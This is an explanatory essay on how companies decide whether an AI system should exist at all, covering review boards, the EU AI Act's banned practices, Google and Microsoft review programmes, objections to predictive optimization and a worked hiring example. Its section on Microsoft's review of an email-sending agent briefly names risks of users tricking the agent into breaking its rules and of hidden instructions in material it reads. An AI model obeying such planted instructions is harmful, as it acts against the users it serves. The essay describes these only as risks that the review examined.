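# Deciding whether an AI system should exist: go or no-go review inside companies

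## Why "does it work?" and "should it exist?" are different questions

In a legitimacy review, a company formally examines whether it should build or use an AI system at all, which is a separate question from whether the system performs well. The review ends in a go or no-go decision: the project continues, continues under conditions, goes back for more work, or stops. The review body is the committee, office or board that carries out the review, whatever the company calls it. Large technology companies began setting up these bodies in the late 2010s.

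Ordinary product checks can fail to examine whether a system should exist, even when they include a good deal of ethics. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) shows this through satire. In the deadpan style of a technical paper, it describes an algorithm that selects elderly people to be ground into nutritious slurry, as a remedy for food shortages and an ageing population. It judges the algorithm by a prominent ethical framework, Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, which covers how the algorithm treats different groups, whether somebody answers for its decisions, and whether people can see how it reaches them. After standard audits and drastic improvements in the algorithm's scores, the paper calls the result "a more ethical and beneficent system", even though it still grinds up old people.

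*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) extends the joke to language models by satirizing pluralistic alignment, the effort to make models reflect the differing values of many communities. A fictional company asks 32 communities whom they would prefer to mulch, and counts its system a success when the mulching rate for each group (immigrants, disabled people, dissidents) matches the local preference. Anyone the system selects has ten seconds to appeal. The fictional researchers leave refusal of AI to others as out of scope, and conclude that the real challenge is "the need to mulch more carefully". Real reviewers can also miss the question of whether a system should exist if the first question on the review form is how the team will reduce the harms.

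A satire is not evidence of how often companies do this, but it does show that a checklist can include every property worth having and still omit the system's purpose.

### Performance, safety, legality, legitimacy

Performance means that a system does what its designers want, accurately enough and at an acceptable cost. An algorithm that selects people to be mulched performs very well if it picks the intended people every time. Safety concerns harm from malfunction, misuse or unplanned behaviour. An engineer could make the mulching system very safe in this sense by adding guards to keep bystanders away from the blades, because the deaths it is designed to cause would not count as safety failures. Legality depends on what local law currently permits, and a legislature could legalise mulching. Legitimacy concerns whether anyone should build or use the system at all, given its purpose and the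 power it gives some people over others.

Legal approval used to be very weak evidence that an AI system should exist. IBM recalls in *Reflecting on IBM's AI Ethics Board* that when the board received its mandate in 2019, few specific regulations covered AI, and the European Union would not propose its AI Act for another two years.

A tool that predicts badly is hard to justify, so poor performance can make a project illegitimate, but performing well is not enough to make it legitimate. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives the example of a person who invests far better than a spendthrift friend and has the friend's interests at heart, but still has no right to run the friend's finances. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, the paper separates questions about power into who may hold it, how the holder exercises it, and for what ends. Accuracy, efficiency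 and fairness all concern how the holder exercises power, so a system can do well on all three without settling who may hold it.

They also warn against treating public acceptance as proof of legitimacy. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out, and outsiders rarely see enough of a proprietary decision system to judge it. A customer survey is therefore weak evidence that a system is legitimate.

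Much automated decision making exercises a power that the law has already granted, such as an employer's power to screen applicants or an insurer's power to set premiums. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that such powers need no second authorisation. In their view, the question of authorisation arises again only when a system changes who holds the power or what the power is. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants for risk before trial. It gave its private developer, Northpointe, influence over detention decisions that had belonged to the state.

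### Where the question came from

The question predates the present AI industry. Baumer and Silberman (2011), in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, addressed researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computing devices. Researchers there routinely ended a study with ideas for new designs and rarely concluded that technology was out of place. Baumer and Silberman proposed three questions:

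- Is there an equally viable low-tech or no-tech approach?
- Might the technology do more harm than the situation it is meant to address?
- Does it solve a version of the problem that a computer can handle, in place of the problem itself?

In one of their everyday examples, they contrasted using temperature sensors to map a garden's warm spots with getting advice from neighbouring gardeners. In another, churchgoers hesitated over a handheld device for taking notes during services because they thought it might disturb their "inner stillness". A carbon calculator can show that a hybrid car emits less than a petrol one, but it leaves out the pollution from the battery and does little to encourage cycling instead. The two still supported building technology, and headed one of their recommendations "Don't Stop Building". In another recommendation, they asked designers to publish the alternatives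 they had abandoned and explain why.

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale brought the question into the debate about algorithms in *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability* (2019). He describes a first wave of research that improves existing systems and a second wave that asks whether anyone should use them at all and, if so, who should govern them. In facial recognition, first-wave researchers found that many systems identify minority faces poorly, and they worked to fix this. Second-wave critics asked whether inclusion is the right goal for a technology often used for oppression. Pasquale thought in 2019 that the two waves were largely complementary, because the critics slowed deployment enough to give first-wave researchers time to fix the systems. He expected conflicts later, for instance over adding more minority faces to the databases.

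In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) put legitimacy before fairness. In their view, if an institution is unjust at its root, debating how it shares out its decisions achieves nothing and may even help it survive. They also observe that advocates often attack a system for bias because bias is easier to argue than illegitimacy, and that a firm can then equalise its decisions between groups and keep using the system.

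Barocas and colleagues also explain why a private firm should care about legitimacy. The more power a firm has over people, the more it needs them to accept that power as legitimate, because otherwise they find ways to resist, notably through the law. Legitimacy matters much less when little is at stake for the individual. Banks can run fraud detection on credit cards with little concern about it, for example, because a US customer's liability is capped at $50 under certain conditions. When the stakes are high, Barocas and colleagues argue that the decision-maker must connect what the system predicts to goals that everyone affected can share, show that it is accurate, and give people a way to change or contest the result.

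Stone and Mittelstadt object that these are "how" and "what" conditions again, and that a firm could meet all of them without being entitled to the power. This is a good philosophical objection, but a company cannot settle by its own investigation whether it is entitled to make decisions about other people's lives. Its staff can check the textbook's conditions from inside the company, which makes those conditions more practical for a review body.

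### Three kinds of automation

Barocas and colleagues distinguish three things that an organisation may be doing when it automates decisions about people.

- It may write existing rules into software. A benefits agency does this with its eligibility policy, and an employer does it when a program rejects every applicant who lacks a listed qualification. Machine learning has no obvious role. Programmers can misread a vague policy, and the software may have no field for the fact that matters: an assessor for a state home-care programme once recorded that a person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee.
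- It may train a model to imitate past human judgments, as when software learns from teachers' marks to grade essays. The model can smooth out inconsistencies between teachers. It can also copy their prejudices, or arrive at similar marks by a poor route, such as rewarding sophisticated vocabulary.
- It may have a model derive a new rule from data by predicting some outcome, and then act on the predictions. The textbook's name for this is predictive optimization. Police patrol where a model expects crime, and lenders favour applicants who resemble past borrowers who repaid.

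The distinction helps a reviewer see where the reasons for a decision come from. With hand-written rules, somebody deliberated over the policy, and the reviewer can ask to see it. A model that imitates people inherits reasons that those people may never have put into words. In predictive optimization, which has drawn the heaviest criticism, people deliberate mainly over the choice of target, and the data determine the weight of everything else.

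The simpler kinds need review too. The home-care programme with the amputee was in Arkansas, where new software sharply cut the hours of help that some people received under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) reports that nobody in the state could explain to one beneficiary why the hours had gone down. The beneficiary asked the state to turn the system off and go back to human assessors, which took three years and a state court ruling. The paper distinguishes repair, which keeps a system and corrects it, from abandonment, which starts from doubt that the system should exist, and the beneficiary was asking for abandonment.

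The scheme covers decisions about people. A voice-cloning tool doesn't make such decisions, so a review body has to reason about it differently.

### The ethics board and the product gate

Companies that wanted a procedure for the question had two older models to hand.

The research ethics board grew out of abuses in medicine. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed several hundred Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them what they had, and it withheld penicillin after that became the standard treatment. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which made review boards a condition of federal funding for research on human subjects. A board reviews a study's plan before anyone enrols. It weighs the risks against the expected benefits and checks that participants will give informed consent. It then approves the study, requires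 changes or rejects it. Under the federal rules, university or hospital officials may not approve a study that the board has rejected.

An institutional review board protects the people in a study from researchers who would put results ahead of their welfare. Under federal rules, the board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy, among the risks it weighs. It could approve a well-run study that uses volunteers' faces to develop a system for spotting criminals without considering the people the police would later scan.

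The staged product gate comes from management. Robert Cooper, a Canadian business scholar, gave it its best-known form in 1990. He divided product development into stages that run from a quick preliminary assessment through a business case, development and testing to launch, with a gate before each one. At a gate, senior managers compare the project's results with criteria fixed beforehand, then decide whether to continue the project, kill it, put it on hold or send it back. Each stage costs more than the one before, so the gates let managers stop weak products before the company has spent much on them. The criteria are mainly technical and commercial, so a gate of this type would stop the mulching machine if there were no market for its slurry.

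The AI reviews that companies later built combine features of ethics boards and gates. They consider the people at risk, as an ethics board does, and require someone to say yes or no at a fixed point, as a gate does. Google's *AI Principles review process*, for example, moves through intake, analysis, decision and adjustment. Its reviewers weigh benefits against harms and apply precedents from earlier cases, which Google likens to case law. Neither ethics boards nor gates came with a test for whether the finished product should exist, so companies had to write their own. They also had to do so without the legal backing that makes an ethics board's refusal binding.

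Microsoft acted before Google and IBM. Eric Horvitz's web page *Aether Committee* says that he and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, founded the committee in 2016 and that its first year of work was 2017, which Microsoft gives as the launch date. That year, a working group proposed criteria for sending "sensitive" applications to a special review before deployment. In December 2018, Google's *AI Principles updates, six months in* announced a formal review structure and reported more than 100 reviews so far. *Voice mimicry and mind control* (Reuters, 2021) dates IBM's committee to 2018, but IBM's own record puts the mandate a year later. The companies acknowledged to Reuters that only a few years earlier they had been launching chatbots and photo-tagging services with few ethical safeguards and dealing with misuse or bias in later updates.

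### Whether a company should be the one to decide

There is a serious case for deciding outside the company whether a system should exist. The scholars Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, whom Pasquale quotes, ask "Which systems really deserve to be built?" and who decides. They want accountability mechanisms outside companies that the public can use. Rights activists told Reuters that internal committees cannot be truly independent and that competition limits what they disclose. Companies also face financial pressure. Pasquale argues in the essay *Odd Numbers* that even dominant firms answer to investors, who want to see products spread. Bill Foster, a US congressman, told Reuters that a company asked to give up profit for a social goal will point to its shareholders and competitors.

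Stone and Mittelstadt supply the theory behind this position. They doubt that consent can justify high-stakes systems, because people often do not know that a system is being used to judge them, or cannot reasonably avoid it. They are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over the decisions that govern them. Even a conscientious panel of a company's own managers cannot provide such authorisation.

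But companies make this decision anyway. Chappidi and Singh (2026) point out in *To Build or Not to Build?* that AI development begins with a decision to pursue it, "explicit or implicit". Without a review, whoever approves the budget or signs the contract makes the decision implicitly, and probably nobody writes down why. An internal decision also doesn't have to displace a public one. Microsoft (2021) recounts in *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program* that it reviewed a Californian police department's plan to use real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras and judged it premature. The company turned the deal down, and in 2018 it called on governments to regulate the technology.

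A company can't simply wait for the legislature to decide whether a system should exist, because building it in the meantime already answers the question. But this gives no reason to treat the company's answer as final, and it supports refusals much better than approvals. A company needs nobody's permission to decline to make something, but when it approves a system that will judge or watch other people, the only permission it has is its own.

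## Writing the test: what makes a system unacceptable

Before a committee can decide whether an AI system should exist, the company has to write a test made of questions that evidence can settle and that can end a project if the answers are bad. Without one, each member would apply their own idea of harm, and the same proposal might pass or fail depending on who reviewed it. One design is a fixed list of uses that the company will not build or sell, whatever the benefits. The other is a balancing test, in which reviewers weigh the benefits and harms of each proposal.

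### Lists of barred uses

For a company that sells in Europe, legislators have already written part of the list. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited eight practices:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with a similar threshold of harm
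- social scoring, which means rating people over time on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV
- inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons
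- using biometric data to deduce a person's race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation
- identifying people at a distance in real time for law enforcement in public places, with exceptions such as the search for missing persons

Most of these entries prohibit using a technology in a particular setting, rather than the technology itself. For example, an employer may not use a camera to infer whether staff are angry, but that entry does not cover a firm that uses the same technology to test advertisements on paid volunteers.

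The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the list to ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A breach can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

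Lists of banned practices tend to lag behind events, as Article 5 did. In *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, Seck and Maier (2026) describe how sexualised deepfakes of women and girls flooded the social network X after the chatbot Grok gained picture-editing features in late December 2025. For the next eleven months, a company that checked such a feature against Article 5 alone would have found no entry in force that named it. Other laws still applied, and investigations into X began almost at once.

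A list requires judgement too. Under the new ban, a provider may be liable even for a system with an innocent purpose, if the forbidden images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The maker of a general image editor therefore has to judge which misuse it can foresee and whether its filters match the state of the art. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, calls for a case-by-case assessment under the whole article.

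The law also doesn't cover every customer. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, says that companies still export systems the Act prohibits within the EU, and lists this among the Act's unsolved problems. A company can avoid doing this by applying its own list of unacceptable systems everywhere.

Google published the best-known company list in June 2018, days after confirming that it would not renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", Google ruled out weapons, technologies likely to cause overall harm, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not say how Google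 would be accountable for following its principles.

Google took the list down on 4 February 2025. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) compared the page with earlier screenshots. Asked for comment, a Google spokesperson shared a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. Google's *AI Principles* now favour projects where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". The 2018 text used much the same formula as a general aim and to qualify the entry on overall harm, but it did not qualify the entries on weapons and surveillance this way. A weapons project that the list would once have ruled out can now be considered by weighing its benefits against its risks.

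Google could withdraw its promise at any time, but the withdrawal made the news within a day. If a company with only a balancing test starts to judge surveillance contracts more leniently, outsiders can't see the change.

Microsoft barred one use of AI before the law did. In June 2022 it announced that it would retire the Azure Face features that claimed to infer people's emotions, along with others that guessed attributes such as age and gender. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year to stop. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, said that experts did not agree on what emotions are, that the inferences did not carry over reliably between uses, regions and demographic groups, and that the features raised privacy concerns. Reuters reported that Google's senior review panel had held back new emotion-reading services in 2020, partly because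 facial cues are associated with different feelings in different cultures. Microsoft kept the capability for Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people, so its ban, too, applied to a kind of use.

Teams can read a list before spending any money, and a reviewer doesn't have to win an argument against a profitable deal. Lists suit uses where the company is confident that no plausible benefit would change its answer. But staff also assume that anything not listed is allowed. A team can also get around an entry by describing its system differently, for instance by calling emotion inference "engagement analytics".

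### Weighing each proposal

A balancing test can deal with uses that nobody foresaw. Alongside its 2018 list, Google set out four factors for judging technologies with several uses: the technology's primary purpose and how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful use; whether it was unique or generally available; the scale of its impact; and whether Google was supplying a general tool or building a custom one. These factors are sensible, though availability is hard to weigh. A refusal prevents less harm if a competitor sells the same thing, but in a crowded market that reasoning would excuse nearly any product.

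Balancing benefits against harms tends to favor approval. The people who propose a project know its benefits in detail, usually in money, while the harms are uncertain and fall on outsiders. There is no unit for measuring whether benefits "substantially outweigh" harms, so a reviewer who disagrees can only offer a different impression. The team can also propose a mitigation for every harm, after which the benefits nearly always seem greater.

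One partial remedy is to have someone look for objections. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) proposes that help given to a decision-maker is legitimate only if its justification convinces the people it is meant for and comes from an active search for "as many and as diverse counterarguments as possible". In a company review, the file would have to contain the best objections that someone outside the project could find.

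A company can use both designs. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes "restricted uses", for which its Office of Responsible AI sets specific limits, and "sensitive uses", which could affect people's life opportunities, safety or human rights and need extra scrutiny. When no list decides a case, the outcome depends heavily on what reviewers presume at the start. If they have to prove harm, most uncertain projects will pass.

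### Seven objections to predicting people's futures

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues for a presumption against systems used for predictive optimization, the practice of acting on a model's predictions about individuals. This is a large class of systems, and the paper raises seven objections to it.

1. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring is wasted if the student is leaving because of a move to another city. The decision can also change the outcome: a higher bail amount, set because a defendant looks risky, can make reoffending more likely.
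2. The model predicts something measurable in place of what the decision-maker cares about. Optum's ImpactPro, which selects patients for extra care, used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Patients with poor access to care cost less without being any healthier.
3. The people in the training data differ from the people the system will judge. The Public Safety Assessment, a pre-trial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in that data, so the tool's risk thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.
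4. Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately, with or without machine learning. COMPAS had access to 137 facts about each defendant, and a simple formula that used two of them did nearly as well.
5. Technical fixes cannot remove unequal performance between groups. When an outcome is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect score cannot meet every reasonable definition of fairness at once. Even a statistically fair system leaves the causes of the difference in place.
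6. A real right to contest decisions uses up much of the saving from automation, because people need an explanation, access to their data and someone to review their appeal. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, many of them on the basis of incorrect data. They had no recourse, and the government eventually resigned over the scandal.
7. People adapt to the measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law. One proposed score would have allocated donor kidneys by how long patients would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a new one, which gave everybody with kidney trouble a reason to take less care.

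To test the objections, Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 systems of this kind, and checked eight especially consequential ones. They found at least partial evidence for all seven objections in all eight systems. This result is not fully independent support for the objections, because they drew the objections from past controversies and counted their own analysis, or findings about similar systems, as partial evidence. For the hiring platform HireVue, the evidence was concrete for three objections (training data, contestability and gaming) and partial for the other four.

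Organisations also have good reasons to like prediction. Written rules are crude, and few organisations test whether their rules work. Human judgement is expensive, biased and inconsistent. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where the decision doesn't affect the rain, so a forecast is all you need. Wang and colleagues reply that they came across no real case in which a forecast was enough to find the best intervention, though they ask less of low-stakes systems, such as a travel agency's targeted advertisements.

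The evidence in *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) best supports placing a burden of proof on developers. The paper offers 27 questions for them to answer before deployment, and would not let a project proceed without satisfactory answers. How much a failure proves is less settled. The abstract of the 2023 draft calls predictive optimization systems "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract of the 2024 journal version says that they fail on their own terms. The later criticism is that they don't deliver the promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so it might not apply to a system that delivered all three.

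### Questions a committee can answer

Reviewers should reject some proposals before they even consider ethics, because the system would not work. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argue that debates about AI policy too readily assume that the products work. They describe tasks that no system could perform, engineering faults, breakdowns after release, and sellers' false or exaggerated claims. A system that cannot do what its makers claim has no benefit to weigh against its harms, and discussing how to use it fairly makes it seem more credible than it is.

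For example, Epic, a large US health technology company, claimed that its sepsis predictor scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of US hospitals used the tool before a 2021 study measured 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. A committee that asked for a trial on a hospital's own patients could have discovered the lower performance without any ethical theory. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) similarly turns social scientists' concern with validity, or whether a measure captures what it should, into questions about whether to build a predictive tool.

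A workable test could put four questions to every proposal that the list has not already ended:

1. Does the system do what its makers claim, for the people and in the place where the company will use it?
2. What is it for, and would the company be willing to explain that purpose to the people it affects?
3. Can those people refuse it without losing something they need, and can they get a wrong decision changed?
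4. What would the company do if it could not use AI, and how much worse would that be?

A clear "no" to the first question ends the review. The team can come back with better evidence, but the committee should record that it did not consider the other questions. Otherwise, the team may treat a more accurate model as approved.

The test asks about a system's purpose because teams often describe only its mechanism. "Scores customers by loyalty" does not tell a reviewer whether the company will reward loyal customers or charge them more because they are unlikely to leave. If the team would rather not tell customers which it is, that reluctance is important to the committee's decision.

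Reviewers should look at what happens to people who refuse the system or contest its decisions. A shopper who dislikes a chatbot can phone the shop, but a tenant whose only available landlord uses a screening score cannot realistically opt out. An appeal is of little use unless the person handling it has the time, information and authority to reverse the result.

Teams tend to answer the question about alternatives last and badly, because by then they have a model to defend. IBM's board considered it early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when a client wanted facial recognition that could spot fevers and face coverings. According to Reuters, the board concluded that manual checks would suffice and intrude less on privacy. Where applicants compete for scarce places, Wang and colleagues suggest simple published criteria, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A committee should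 also adopt their concession that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would cause other serious harms.

### A worked example: applicants who may quit

Suppose a retail chain proposes a system that reads job applications, predicts which applicants would quit within a year, and rejects them automatically. The idea is realistic, since Wang and colleagues report that hiring software has already been used to predict whether flight attendants would stay for a year. Suppose also that the system's predictions are accurate and that it passes the group-fairness tests the retailer chose.

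The EU's list doesn't settle whether the system is acceptable. The AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, which imposes duties on them but doesn't ban them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for those duties. Some versions of the system could still be unlawful. Mondaq's summary of the Commission's guidelines on Article 5 includes, as an example of prohibited scoring, a public labour agency that rates unemployed people using unrelated data such as marital status, chronic illness or a history of addiction. A retailer that used the same data in its system would be taking a legal risk.

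Better engineering can answer several of the objections. Poor prediction is ruled out by assumption. The training data is a harder problem, because the retailer knows how long its past employees stayed but not whether the people it rejected would have stayed. It can find out by hiring some applicants at random, whatever their score, and tracking them for a year. This costs money, but without it the retailer has no good grounds for calling the system accurate. The retailer can also reduce gaming by verifying job histories and dropping answers that are easy to fake, although it will then rely more on facts that applicants cannot change, such as how far they live from the shop.

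Fairness between groups is only partly a technical matter. Take two groups of 100 applicants who differ in how often they quit:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would quit within a year | 50 | 20 |
| Rejected by the system | 50 | 20 |
| Rejected, and would have quit | 40 | 16 |
| Rejected, but would have stayed | 10 | 4 |
| Share of stayers wrongly rejected | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

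In both groups, 80% of rejections are correct, and the system rejects 80% of the applicants who would quit. The retailer can truthfully report that it treats the groups equally on both measures. Yet a reliable applicant from group A is four times as likely to be wrongly rejected as one from the other group. A more accurate model would shrink this gap, but as long as the groups quit at different rates, only a perfect model could close it while keeping the other two measures equal. If a system passes "the fairness tests", someone has chosen which tests mattered, and the committee should ask why they chose those.

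Other objections would remain however much the model improved. The retailer wants good staff, but quitting is a narrow measure of that. It counts someone who sells superbly but leaves after ten months as a failure, and someone who is rude to customers for five years as a success. The team could choose a different target, but a sales figure or a manager's rating would miss other things.

A correct forecast also doesn't by itself justify rejecting an applicant. If people leave because the shop changes their shifts at short notice, the model will learn to pick applicants who put up with that, and a more accurate model will pick them more reliably. The retailer then has less reason to fix its scheduling. Quitting is one of the few ways shop workers can put pressure on an employer, and this system penalises applicants who are likely to quit.

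Some people will quit because of illness, pregnancy or a relative who needs care. Even if the retailer never gives the model these facts, gaps in a work history can be signs of them, and the model may become more accurate by using those signs.

Applicants have almost no way to contest the decision. They can correct a wrong date on a form, but they can't disprove a forecast that they will leave within a year, because they would have to take the job and stay, and the rejection prevents that. Explaining the score to them would not change this.

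The retailer still has a strong case. It has to turn most applicants away somehow, and none of them has a right to the job. When new staff leave after a few weeks, their training is wasted, their colleagues have to cover the shifts, and someone who would have stayed has missed out. Recruiters already guess who will stay, often from a patchy CV, and hardly anyone checks how wrong or prejudiced those guesses are. An accurate model could give jobs to people whom a recruiter would have dismissed. Wang and colleagues' own criteria are also less demanding here, because the employer is private, applicants can usually try other employers, and the system offers an opportunity rather than imposing a burden, as a bail tool does.

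This shows that prediction can have a place in hiring, but it is a weaker defence of automatic rejection, because the retailer has alternatives besides a careless recruiter. It could describe the shifts honestly before people apply, improve conditions in the shops that lose the most staff, or draw lots among qualified applicants. The argument that applicants can go elsewhere also holds only while employers judge them differently. If every chain in town buys the same product, one score can lead all of them to reject the same person.

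On these facts, a committee should refuse the automatic rejections. It could let the retailer analyse past resignations to find out which shops and shifts drive people away, without scoring individual applicants. The decision would be much closer if people still left in large numbers after the retailer had fixed what it could, and a trial with randomly hired applicants confirmed the forecasts, particularly for a score that a recruiter sees beside other evidence. The decision record should make clear that the committee objected to rejecting people on a forecast they cannot answer, so that nobody thinks a more accurate model would resolve the objection.

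## Choosing which projects to review, and at what stage

A large company may start thousands of AI projects a year, and no committee can review each one as closely as the retailer's hiring system needed. Triage is the first step, which sorts projects into those that need full review and those that do not. It probably settles more cases than the committee does, because a project cleared at triage never reaches anyone with the authority to refuse it.

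### From inventory to routing

Triage starts with an inventory, since a company can't sort systems it doesn't know it has. Each entry needs at least the system's owner, its purpose, the people it affects and any supplier. The definition of "AI" should be broad. The software that cut home-care hours in Arkansas applied written rules, and a team with a similar program might leave it off a list of AI systems in good faith.

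Some governments publish their inventories of AI systems. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) counts 75 use cases on Maryland's list and 31 systems on Connecticut's, and gives a good reason for publishing them: people who want to complain need to know which system to name. Companies rarely have to publish theirs, but if all staff can read the inventory, a colleague can notice when something is missing from it.

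The project team then answers a short questionnaire. The questions should be factual, because a team that wants to launch will tend to answer "no" to "Could this system harm anyone?" A question such as "Does the system rank people who are applying for something?" is harder to answer misleadingly, and someone else can check the answer.

A project proposing a barred use goes no further. Certain other answers are triggers, which send a project to full review whatever its other answers are. The remaining projects receive a standard set of requirements. A points system is riskier than triggers because a string of harmless answers can outweigh one serious one. An answer of "I don't know" should send the form to a person and never count as a "no".

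Microsoft used a questionnaire of this kind to prepare for the EU's list of prohibited practices. According to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company asked its engineering teams questions designed to find out whether a system might involve a banned practice. Experts read the answers and followed up on the unclear ones. The questions stayed in the company's workflow tool, so teams with new systems answer them too.

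### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme

Microsoft has documented its triage in unusual detail. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a project needs a Sensitive Use review if its foreseeable use or misuse could lead to any of these:

- a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that prioritises access to healthcare
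- significant physical or psychological injury, as with a safety alert system in an industrial workplace
- a restriction of people's human rights, or of their ability to realise them, as with computer vision in public spaces that could limit the right to assemble

These triggers depend on a system's consequences, so the same model can need review in one product and not in another. They also cover systems built with good intentions. A safety alert system is meant to protect workers, but workers who rely on it may be hurt when it fails. The retailer's hiring system would need review because it affects who gets a job.

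In practice, Microsoft reads the triggers broadly. It reviewed Copilot Cowork, which sends emails and schedules meetings on a user's behalf, because the product is an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps using other software). None of the triggers mentions agents. A broad reading is sensible when a technology is new and its harms are unknown, but it means a team can't always tell from the written criteria whether its project needs review. In 2025 the company added an Emerging Technologies programme, which gives teams early guidance on capabilities that company policies may not yet cover.

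From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features and more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews. Over 30% of the Sensitive Use cases concerned agents or similar autonomous functions, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. Microsoft doesn't explain how the two sets of reviews overlap, so these figures don't show what share of projects count as sensitive. More than 450 cases a year is nearly nine a week, which is a lot for any group expected to consider each one carefully.

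Full review also doesn't guarantee that anyone asks whether the product should exist. In Microsoft's account of the Cowork review, the main risks were users tricking the agent into breaking its rules, hidden instructions in the material it reads, harmful content and inaccuracy. These mostly concern how well the agent behaves. One resulting limit does concern purpose, since Cowork refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or profile people by protected characteristics. But the account doesn't mention any discussion of whether software should send emails in a person's name.

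### What a questionnaire lets through

Even a good questionnaire makes mistakes, and their number depends on how rare serious cases are. Suppose a company receives 2,500 proposals a year, and 100 of them deserve full review. The questionnaire catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the other 2,400.

| | Deserve full review | Do not deserve it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to full review | 90 | 240 | 330 |
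| Cleared | 10 | 2,160 | 2,170 |
| Total | 100 | 2,400 | 2,500 |

The committee receives 330 cases, or six or seven at each weekly meeting, and nearly three-quarters of them didn't need its review. Reviewers who see one harmless project after another may get used to approving them. Ten projects that deserved full review go ahead without it.

The company could make the questionnaire more sensitive. If a stricter version caught 98 of the 100 serious projects but flagged a quarter of the rest, 698 cases would go to full review. That means 368 more reviews to catch eight more serious projects, or 46 reviews for each one. This might be worth it if a missed project could ruin people's lives, but not if the committee copes by spending half as long on every case. A quick second look by one trained reviewer, between the questionnaire and the committee, would probably be a better use of the time.

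The ten missed projects are hard to find afterwards, because nobody examines what triage has cleared. An audit of 200 randomly chosen cleared projects would have a nearly 40% chance of finding none of them, which might wrongly convince the company that its questionnaire was working. Auditors will find more if they concentrate on projects that came close to a trigger or that changed their answers before submitting. The company can also run the questionnaire on old projects that everyone now agrees were serious, to see how many it would have caught.

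The example also leaves out deliberately misleading answers. Teams soon learn which answers lead to a long review, and a team that describes its product as "decision support" may avoid a question about automated decisions. Someone outside the team should therefore compare a sample of the answers with the product's design documents and sales material. Any employee should also be able to refer a project to the committee, whatever the answers on the form.

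### At the idea stage or before launch

Stopping a project costs the least when it is only an idea. Robert Cooper's product gates are based on this principle, which matters even more for a review that may conclude that the product shouldn't exist.

Late review favours approval even when everyone reasons well. Suppose a product would earn $6 million and cost $5 million to build, and reviewers could value the expected harm to outsiders at $3 million. At the idea stage, the costs and harm exceed the earnings by $2 million, so the reviewers should refuse. Just before launch, the $5 million has already been spent, so they compare $6 million of earnings with $3 million of harm and, by the same test, should approve. If a company always reasons this way, its teams learn to build products before seeking review.

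Real harms seldom have a known price, and an objection to a product's purpose doesn't weaken as the company spends more. But the objection is harder to raise once colleagues have worked on the product for a year and sales staff have promised it to customers.

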